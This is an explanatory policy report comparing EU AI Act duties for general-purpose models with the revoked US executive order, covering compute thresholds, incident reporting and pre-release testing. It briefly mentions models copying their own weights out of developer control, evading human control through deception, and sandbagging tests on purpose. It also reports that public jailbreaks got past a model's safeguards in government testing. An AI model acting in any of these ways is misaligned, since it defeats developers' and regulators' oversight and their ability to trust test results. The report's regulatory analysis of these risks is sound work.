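Providers must "assess and mitigate" possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether the risks arise from a model's development, release or use. A company that finds a dangerous capability in its model must therefore reduce the risk, whereas the US order only required companies to report it.

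The article does not state how far a provider must reduce the risk. It sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe, for example, and does not list required safeguards. A provider also does not need the Commission's permission before it releases a model. It makes its own judgement first, and the Commission can challenge that judgement later.

The words "at Union level" refer to effects on the EU as a whole. The Act defines a systemic risk partly by its significant impact on the EU market, so a danger confined to another continent would probably not count. This limit may matter little in practice, since a model that helps people make biological weapons in one place can usually do so in another.

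The European Commission expects providers to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. It counts the lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, the main stage of training in which a model acquires its general abilities, so a provider that first assesses risks just before release has started late. Article 2 excludes development and testing before release from the Act, which is hard to reconcile with this reading unless the duty applies only to models that the developer goes on to market.

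Reducing a risk does not remove a model from the upper tier. In the guidelines, the Commission rejects the argument that a model with good safeguards poses no systemic risk. If it accepted that argument, a provider could use its safeguards to escape the duty to maintain them.

#### Reporting serious incidents

Providers must track and document serious incidents. They must report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". Article 55 gives no deadline in days, but the Code of Practice does.

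The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition was written for AI systems, but the European Commission applies the same list to models in its guidelines. The Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control.

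That addition is important because a stolen model may harm nobody for months. If providers had to report a theft only after it caused one of the listed harms, the AI Office might not learn of it until someone had misused the model. But the addition comes from guidelines that do not bind providers or the courts, so a provider could dispute it.

#### Protecting the model and its infrastructure

The fourth duty is to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, including the data centre that houses it. The European Commission says the duty is meant to prevent theft and misuse.

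Article 55 requires adequate protection but does not specify which attackers providers must be able to resist. Measures that would stop an ordinary criminal may not stop a foreign intelligence service. The US order was more explicit about the threat, since developers had to report how they protected training against "sophisticated threats", but it did not require any protection.

Guarding a model's weights against theft is pointless once the developer has published them. Article 55 makes no exception for open models, although a provider could still protect the weights before release and secure its own servers afterwards.

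### When modifying a model makes someone a provider

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. As a general test, the European Commission's guidelines require that the modification significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

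The European Commission's guidelines use one third of the original model's training compute as an indicative threshold for when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider. For example, if a systemic-risk model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that modifies it with more than 10^25 FLOP becomes a provider, while one that uses less normally does not. According to the guidelines, few modifications are currently this large.

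If the second company does not know how much compute the developer used and cannot estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is one third of the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that modified the model in this example with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would stay below the limit if it knew the original figure, but exceed it if it did not.

A company that becomes the provider of a modified lower-tier model must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the model is in the upper tier, the company must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risks. This implies that the original provider remains responsible for anticipating smaller modifications.

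The compute rule can miss dangerous changes. Removing a model's safeguards, for example, often takes little compute, so it would normally fall below the limit. Such a change might still meet the general test if it greatly increased the systemic risk, but the guidelines give no example of this.

The rule applies only to modifiers other than the original provider. If the original provider improves its model after the main pre-training run, the Commission regards the result as the same model, however much compute the improvement uses. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, control over the weights helps determine whether the customer or the original provider counts as the modifier.

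### Models on the market before August 2025

Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission says this extra time covers a model's entire lifecycle. The Commission also takes a broad view of what counts as the same model, so if a provider released a model in June 2025 and improved it in 2026 without a new pre-training run, the improved version would still seem to benefit from the 2027 deadline.

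Providers of these older models do not have to retrain them or make them "unlearn" material if doing so is impossible for actions already taken or would be a disproportionate burden. Some providers may no longer know exactly what data they used. They must use their copyright policy and training summary to disclose and justify such gaps.

A model still in training on 2 August 2025 received no such extension. Its provider had to meet the duties on release and, if the model posed systemic risk, was expected to notify the Commission within two weeks of 2 August. The Commission promised particular consideration for companies that had never marketed a systemic-risk model. It could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, so even providers of new models faced little immediate risk from a breach in the first year.

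### The EU duties beside the US reporting list

The table compares the EU duties with the reports that section 4.2(a) of the order required from developers. It includes the Article 52 duty to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model.

| EU duty | Counterpart in the US reporting list |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Partial: information on current and planned training |
| Information for companies that build on the model | None |
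| Copyright policy | None |
| Public summary of training content | None |
| EU representative for foreign providers | None |
| Notification of a systemic-risk model | Reports on current and planned development |
| Evaluation, including adversarial testing | Results of any relevant red-team tests |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Description of any related safety measures |
| Reports of serious incidents | None |
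| Protection of the model and its infrastructure | Description of protections for training and weights |

Most of the overlap is in the upper tier. The order required developers to describe their testing, risk reduction and security measures, whereas Article 55 requires them to carry out such measures. In August 2024, when the order was still in force, Smith and colleagues drew the same contrast for testing.

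The lower-tier duties largely serve business customers, copyright holders and the public, all of whom the US reporting scheme left out. Under the order, developers reported to the government, which generally had to keep the reports confidential on request.

The order went further than the Act in requiring developers to supply information on an ongoing basis. Article 53 lets a provider keep its technical documentation on file until the AI Office requests it. Apart from notifications and serious incident reports, Articles 52 to 55 contain no general duty to report regularly, though the Commission encourages providers of systemic-risk models to report more voluntarily.

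The US list had a gap because it included no duty to report incidents. The order required developers to describe how they protected a model's weights, but did not specifically require them to report a theft of those weights. BIS might have asked about thefts under the draft rule's broad item on safety and national security. Smith and colleagues suggested that the United States could require companies to tell American authorities about any incident they reported to the EU.

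Two US reporting requirements have no direct counterpart in Articles 53 to 55. Developers had to report who owned and who possessed their models' weights, and owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

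## The two compute thresholds applied to the same models

The order's threshold of 10^26 operations was ten times the Act's 10^25 FLOP. A developer above the US threshold had to report, whereas a provider above the EU threshold can try to show that its model does not belong in the upper tier.

### The US thresholds for models and clusters

Section 4.2(b) of the order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters companies had to report, and to update these technical conditions regularly. The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the new conditions were ready, the following figures from the Federal Register (2023) applied:

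- **Models in general:** more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- **Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA:** more than 10^23 operations.
- **Computing clusters:** a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre whose machines exchange data at over 100 gigabits per second.

BIS never finalized its draft rule, so these interim figures stayed in place until the order ended. The order had no procedure for a developer to argue that a model above the threshold was harmless. It also had no procedure for covering a single dangerous model below the threshold, so the Commerce Department would have had to change the conditions for every developer.

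The order does not explain the low figure for biological models. One possible reason is that a specialised model may be dangerous at a much smaller size than a chatbot. But the figure is hard to reconcile with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which required broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters. A model trained only on DNA hardly has broad training data, and it can exceed 10^23 operations with far fewer parameters. BIS planned to cover these models in a separate survey.

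The Act has no special threshold for biological models. The European Commission's 10^23 FLOP marker applies only to models that generate language, images or video, so a model that works only with protein sequences would normally fall outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models, however much compute its developer used.

A cluster exactly at the US limit, running at full theoretical speed, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the threshold for models. Real clusters are slower, and at half speed the run would take just over 23 days. The European Commission gives a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, so a cluster at the limit would contain about 101,000 of them. Many chips work faster with less precise numbers, and the order did not specify a precision, so fewer chips could also reach the limit.

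The reporting threshold for clusters was high compared with the one for models. A cluster a quarter of the threshold size, running at half its maximum speed, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 93 days. The developer would have had to report the model even though the cluster was too small for its owner to have to report it.

BIS's draft rule in the Federal Register would raise the minimum network speed for a covered cluster to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some slower clusters. It would also drop the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two sites with a fast enough connection. When measuring a cluster's computing speed, the draft would not count the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in their calculations.

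### Notifying the EU and contesting the presumption

Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model passes 10^25 FLOP or after it becomes known that the model will do so. That can become known before training begins. *Recital 112*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that providers plan training and allocate computing resources in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate a model's compute before the main pre-training run.

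Suppose a provider calculates in March that a run starting in May will take 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. It has to notify the Commission in March or early April, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must still track the compute it uses, because later training may push the model over the threshold. BIS's quarterly notices would have covered plans for the next six months, so the US government could have learned of a run at about the same stage.

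A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It must offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, its model does not pose systemic risks. The most direct argument is that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider should support this with benchmark results or, if training is not finished, forecast results. The Commission also strongly advises providers to include details such as the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools.

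Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts them, the model leaves the upper tier when the provider learns of the decision. If the relevant facts change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

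The presumption gets easier to rebut as AI advances, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and the European Commission does not treat them as a fixed level. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could have been among the best in 2023 and be far behind in 2026. It would still be above the threshold, but its provider would have a strong argument for leaving the upper tier. The Commission will also consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. Rebuttal can therefore correct for an outdated threshold, but only one model at a time, with each provider making its own case.

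### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the upper tier if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria for designating a model, starting with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of compute. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Commission's online text of the preamble, includes others, such as the number of business and individual users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission could therefore designate a fairly weak model because many companies depend on it. The US order had no criterion based on the number of users.

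A provider must meet the upper-tier duties from the moment it learns of such a designation. It can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

If a provider passes 10^25 FLOP without notifying the Commission, the Commission can still designate its model and may impose a fine. The duties then apply from the moment the model acquired high-impact capabilities.

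### The power to change the EU threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under powers granted by the Parliament and the Council. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. The threshold was still 10^25 in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

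France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold a year earlier to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* for the regulatory news service MLex. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025.

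The European Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for 2026 and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note seen by MLex (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, February 2026). By April, it had still not committed to a new threshold (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

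A drawback of this order of priorities is that a higher threshold would automatically remove some models from the upper tier. The Commission would then depend more on other criteria to identify dangerous models below the threshold.

### What counts towards each threshold

The EU threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. According to the AI Act Service Desk, this covers activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model). The European Commission's guidelines add detailed rules. The US order did not define how to count compute, and BIS's draft rule settled only some of the questions about counting it.

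| Item | Act, under the Commission's guidelines | Order and BIS draft |
|---|---|---|
| Integer operations | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Fine-tuning | Counted | Training, under the draft |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Testing and red-teaming | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model from which the new one learns | Not counted | Not mentioned |

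Developers mostly use floating-point operations for training, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that this could change. If a company had trained a model entirely with integer operations, which are calculations on whole numbers, those operations would have counted toward the US threshold but would not literally count as floating-point operations under the EU Act. The European Commission counts all operations equally regardless of floating-point precision, so a developer cannot lower its total by using less precise numbers.

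#### One run or several

Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on which operations are counted together. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from scores for its answers. The order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would seem to require a report.

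The BIS draft referred instead to "any AI model training run" above 10^26. It defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but did not specify whether a company had to add up separate runs on the same model. If companies did not have to, they could have avoided reporting by splitting training into stages. The Act's cumulative count would include all the stages.

#### Synthetic data and other people's models

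If a provider generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. It excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a provider may be unable to distinguish that data from other public text. A provider that merges the weights of several models must include the compute used to train all of them.

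The Commission does not count compute that improved a model only through what people learned from it. For example, a company can run 50 small experiments to find a better training method without adding their compute to its total. This makes the count easier, but two companies can report the same compute after doing very different amounts of research.

A provider applies these broad rules when checking whether its model belongs in the upper tier. For models in the lower tier, such as those near the 10^23 FLOP marker, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributed to changing the weights.

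### Estimating a model's training compute

Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text used to train it can estimate its training compute with a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). The European Commission gives the same formula in its guidelines, with P instead of N.

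The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training then works back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations. BIS would have counted the same way, since its draft treated a combined multiplication and addition as two operations.

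#### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is almost four times the EU threshold but only 38% of the US one. That compute alone creates the presumption of high-impact capabilities under the Act, but it did not require a report under the order's interim conditions. Meta would have needed to train a model of this size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

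#### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through a few parts of the model and leaves the rest idle. The estimate must therefore use the 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

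6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU threshold and about 3% of the US one. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, well inside the EU's upper tier. The Commission's version of the formula uses the total number of parameters only for "dense" models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which use all their parameters for every token.

The table adds an invented dense model that passes both thresholds.

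| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Invented model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The formula leaves out compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU may count. Generating a token takes only about two operations per active parameter, because the model makes a prediction without learning from it. DeepSeek would have had to generate about 90 trillion tokens of private training data with a model of the same size for V3 to reach the EU threshold, so the estimate would have to be far too low to change the result.

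#### Counting chips instead

A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware use. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on H100s to train a small language model. At half the peak speed, that comes to about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. This method works for any architecture, but outsiders rarely know how long a company's chips ran or how efficiently it used them.

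The Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported estimate, so a provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. An error of that size would not move Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3 across either threshold.

### How many models pass each threshold

It has become harder for outsiders to count the models above a compute threshold because many developers no longer publish model sizes or the amount of training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, therefore uses indirect evidence. It reviewed the releases of companies with enough hardware for very large training runs, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. For less well-known developers, it looked for models that scored at least as well on common benchmarks as the weaker models known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP.

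High scores are a reasonable way to find candidates, but they do not prove that a developer used a lot of compute. An efficient model such as DeepSeek-V3 can score well while staying below the threshold.

About two models a month passed 10^25 FLOP during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The number was still rising in April 2026, when Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts, mainly from Epoch AI's data, how releases will be distributed across different amounts of compute, and estimates that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

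Few if any models had passed 10^26 when BIS proposed its rule in September 2024. Heim and Koessler found that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, raising a threshold tenfold delays when the largest training runs reach it by only about 20 months. If growth has continued at that pace since Llama 3.1 405B, a run of the same relative size would have passed 10^26 by spring 2025 and would be at around 10^27 by late 2026.

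The US AI Diffusion Framework, an export control plan, used the order's 10^26 figure to identify "controlled models", and some US state laws use it too.

Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use a fixed compute threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Under the order, more models would mainly have meant more reports for BIS to read, whereas under the Act each additional model can mean another set of evaluations, risk assessments and security measures for the Commission to supervise.

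### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Developers can calculate it easily and estimate it before training, and cloud companies can help verify it without learning the details of a model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small companies.

The evidence that compute tracks capabilities comes from research on "scaling laws", which has found that models' prediction errors shrink fairly regularly as developers train them with more compute. Models with smaller errors tend to perform better on useful tasks, and more capable models can do more harm if they fail or people misuse them.

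Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for danger. They want regulators to use it as an initial filter, to learn about large models and make companies study the risks. Evaluations should then determine which safeguards a model needs. Regulators can base precautionary safeguards on compute, but companies should be able to remove any that turn out to be unnecessary.

In their view, both texts mostly follow this approach. The order fits it closely, since passing the threshold only triggered a duty to report. The Act goes further by also requiring upper-tier providers to reduce risks, but the safeguards each provider needs still depend on its risk assessment. The Commission can also correct the threshold's mistakes, by accepting a provider's rebuttal of the presumption for a model above it or by designating a model below it.

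#### Efficiency gains

Better training methods let developers get the same capabilities with less compute. Hooker (2024) questions whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to the limited role that a threshold can play. They expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually rather than suddenly.

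DeepSeek-V3 challenges that expectation. It appeared five months after Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek reported better results than Llama's on most benchmarks, with less than a tenth of the training compute. Part of the gap reflects Meta's choice of a dense model, so it does not show that the whole field became ten times more efficient in five months. But a filter based on compute alone puts Llama 3.1 405B in the EU's upper tier and excludes DeepSeek-V3, despite its better reported results. The Commission could correct this by designating DeepSeek-V3 if it noticed the problem.

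Efficiency gains alone do not show whether a threshold should rise or fall, and Heim and Koessler give reasons for both. If a dangerous capability takes less compute each year, a regulator may need a lower threshold to cover models that have it. But a lower threshold also covers more companies with fewer resources. Experience may also show that models just above the current threshold pose little risk, which would be a reason to raise it.

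The definitions in the two texts support moving the thresholds in opposite directions. The order covered specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, which do not become less serious when better models appear. That supports a lower threshold as efficiency improves. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its threshold should rise as the leading developers use more compute. However, a higher threshold could leave out models that are more dangerous than any that existed when the EU chose 10^25.

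#### Compute spent after pre-training

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the evidence for scaling laws concerns pre-training, that companies fine-tune the same model too often to recalculate each time, and that fine-tuning adds little to the total. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model.

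The argument about size has weakened since 2024 because developers have begun to use much more compute for reinforcement learning, especially to train models that reason at length before they answer. A count that excluded this compute could miss a large part of a model's training, so the EU's cumulative approach now looks like the better choice.

Counting all the compute used to develop a model still misses improvements that need little compute. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Suppose a model uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training and another 1% for such an improvement. Its total is only 6.06 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold, but it might perform as well as a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more. Neither way of counting includes the compute a model uses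 to answer questions after its release, even though longer reasoning can lead to better answers.

#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can acquire some of the larger one's abilities at a much lower cost. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model toward the smaller model's total.

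Suppose a company uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate one trillion tokens of private training data. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The company then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including the new data, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. If the company also had to count the compute used to train Llama, the total would be about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

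The Commission's rule is still defensible, because if it counted the larger model's compute, even a tiny model distilled from a very large one would be presumed to be among the most advanced. But under this rule, low compute is weak evidence of low capability for a model distilled from a much larger one.

#### Self-reported figures

Both systems start with a company's own estimate. A provider close to the EU threshold has an incentive to choose a low estimate, and the 30% margin gives it some room to do so. The Commission can ask for the technical documentation, which covers the computing resources used for training, and can designate a model if its provider should have notified it but did not.

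The US reports on computing clusters would have allowed a rough check on the training compute that companies reported. A cluster at the limit of 10^20 operations per second can perform at most 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a company that claimed to have used more than that to train a model on it in that time would be wrong. The check would not catch a company that reported too little, because the company could have used the rest of the cluster's time to run existing models for customers. The EU AI Act has no equivalent, although a cloud company could help to verify a provider's figures.

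#### Measuring capabilities directly

Critics of compute thresholds could prefer a threshold based on what a model can do. Heim and Koessler agree that capability tests are a better guide to risk, and suggest combining them with compute. Combining compute with the number of users would help find the most widely used models.

US policy has since moved towards measuring models' performance directly. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls for classified benchmarking to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service. Such a test could identify a model like DeepSeek-V3 that performs well with little compute, but it can only be run once the model exists, whereas compute can be estimated beforehand.

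## Testing a model before release under each regime

Neither the order nor the Act explains in detail how to test a large AI model. The order told NIST to write instructions, and the EU set out its own in its Code of Practice. The two sets recommend similar methods, but NIST's were voluntary and still a draft when President Trump revoked the order.

### NIST's draft guidelines

Besides the red-teaming guidelines, section 4.1 of the order required NIST to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Energy Department had 270 days to plan its own tools to test whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

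The US AI Safety Institute wrote the red-teaming guidelines. It was established within NIST after the order to develop tests and guidance for advanced AI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST published a first draft on 26 July 2024, the last day of the 270-day period set by the order. It published a second draft on 15 January 2025, with comments open until 15 March (NIST, 2025), but Trump revoked the order on 20 January. Since NIST had not finished its guidance, the order's interim list of four test subjects, which included biological weapons and self-copying, presumably remained the basis for developers' reports until then.

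The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), sets seven voluntary objectives, ranging from identifying risks before training to monitoring misuse after release. A developer starts by writing "threat profiles". Each profile describes a possible attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks where the model could help, and the resulting harm. The developer then estimates how much risk the model adds beyond what attackers can already do with existing tools, which is little if the model only repeats textbook material.

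The developer next measures what the model can do. NIST suggests starting with fast automated tests and moving to slower, more precise ones if the first results are worrying or unclear. Testers should try to get the best performance out of the model with better prompts, extra software tools or further training, because a determined attacker would do the same. They should also keep test questions out of the training data, since a model trained on the answers will seem more capable than it is.

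A red team then tries to get past the model's safeguards. The draft recommends giving the team a specific goal, a reward for reaching it, and members who are independent of the developer. If the team has less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by giving it more access to the model. The developer should also consider waiving its terms of service and any legal claims, so that the testers don't risk a lawsuit over their work.

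NIST's draft covered only deliberate misuse, not accidental harm. The order was broader, since its definition of a dual-use foundation model included models that could evade human control through deception. A developer could have followed the draft without testing for that ability.

### The institute's voluntary tests

The order entitled the government to reports about models, but not to the models themselves. The US AI Safety Institute instead got access through memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST announced on 29 August 2024. These would let the institute study the companies' major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements. The memorandums were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

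One of the first models the institute tested was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. The institute worked with its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), though each ran its own tests. They tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards, and compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

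The institutes used four methods. They asked the model questions, usually with another model grading the answers. They set it tasks to complete step by step with software tools. Scientists watched it work and judged its abilities, and machine learning experts tried to make it answer harmful requests. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives these scores:

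| Test | Institute | Upgraded model | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving another AI model | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Small gaps in these scores may be due to chance. On the American hacking challenges, for example, the upgraded model solved 13 of 40 and the best comparison model solved 14.

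In biology, the model did about as well as the other models on multiple-choice questions about research tasks, and in most cases far worse than human experts. But when the US institute gave it specialised biology software, it sometimes beat the experts. Testing the model alone would not have shown this, which is why NIST's draft recommended giving models extra tools.

The US institute tested the model's safeguards with publicly known "jailbreaks", inputs designed to make a model ignore its safety training, and most of them worked. UK AISI also routinely got past the safeguards. NIST noted that other models had the same weakness and that developers can also use other protections, so the result alone did not show how risky the model was.

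The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release and described them as preliminary because their time and resources were limited. NIST's announcement of the agreements did not give the US institute the power to delay a model's release, even if the model tested badly.

### What became of the institute

The institute outlasted the order and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the models could do. The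 new agreements allowed tests in classified settings.

The public has since learned less about this work. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. By November it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader. The administration finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

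### The Code of Practice step by step

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the brief duties in Article 55 into ten commitments. Independent experts drafted it.

#### The safety framework

A signatory first writes a framework for assessing and reducing risks. In it, the signatory must set "trigger points" for quick tests during development, for example each time training has used a certain amount of compute. It must also explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and estimate when its models will reach the next level of danger.

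The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the European Commission of its model, and at least two weeks before release. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. After release, it must check at least once a year whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it.

#### Four risks that every signatory must assess

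Samwald and colleagues list four risks that a signatory must assess for every systemic-risk model:

- **Weapons:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** humans can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on power grids.
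- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers.

The first three closely match the examples in the US order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Manipulation has no equivalent in that definition, although the order's interim test list mentioned the use of software to "influence real or virtual events".

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination and the concentration of power. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen, then estimate its likelihood and severity, either as a number or with a word such as "moderate".

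#### How to run the tests

A signatory can choose its test methods, as long as they are at least state of the art and suit the risk. Options include red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. Some tests must be open-ended, because a fixed list of questions cannot reveal abilities that nobody thought to ask about.

Like NIST's draft, the Code requires testers to bring out the model's full abilities. They must at least match the skill of the attackers in the company's own scenarios and give the model the tools it is likely to have when in use. They must also guard against "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does worse because it is being tested. NIST's advice on capability tests concentrates on human attackers and has no comparable warning.

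A company that relies on safeguards to make a risk acceptable must also test those safeguards, including against people who try to break them. A test like the US-UK one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would therefore matter a great deal if the company justified release by the model's refusal of harmful requests, and less if it relied mostly on other protections.

The Code suggests that testers have a relevant doctorate, three years of work experience or a similar qualification, and treats 20 business days as enough for most tests. It also says testers should get a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible and, where appropriate, access to its internal calculations.

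#### When outsiders must test the model

Both the company's own staff and independent outsiders must test the model. An outsider counts as independent only if it does not depend on the company for money, operations or management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice allows two exceptions to the requirement for outside testing.

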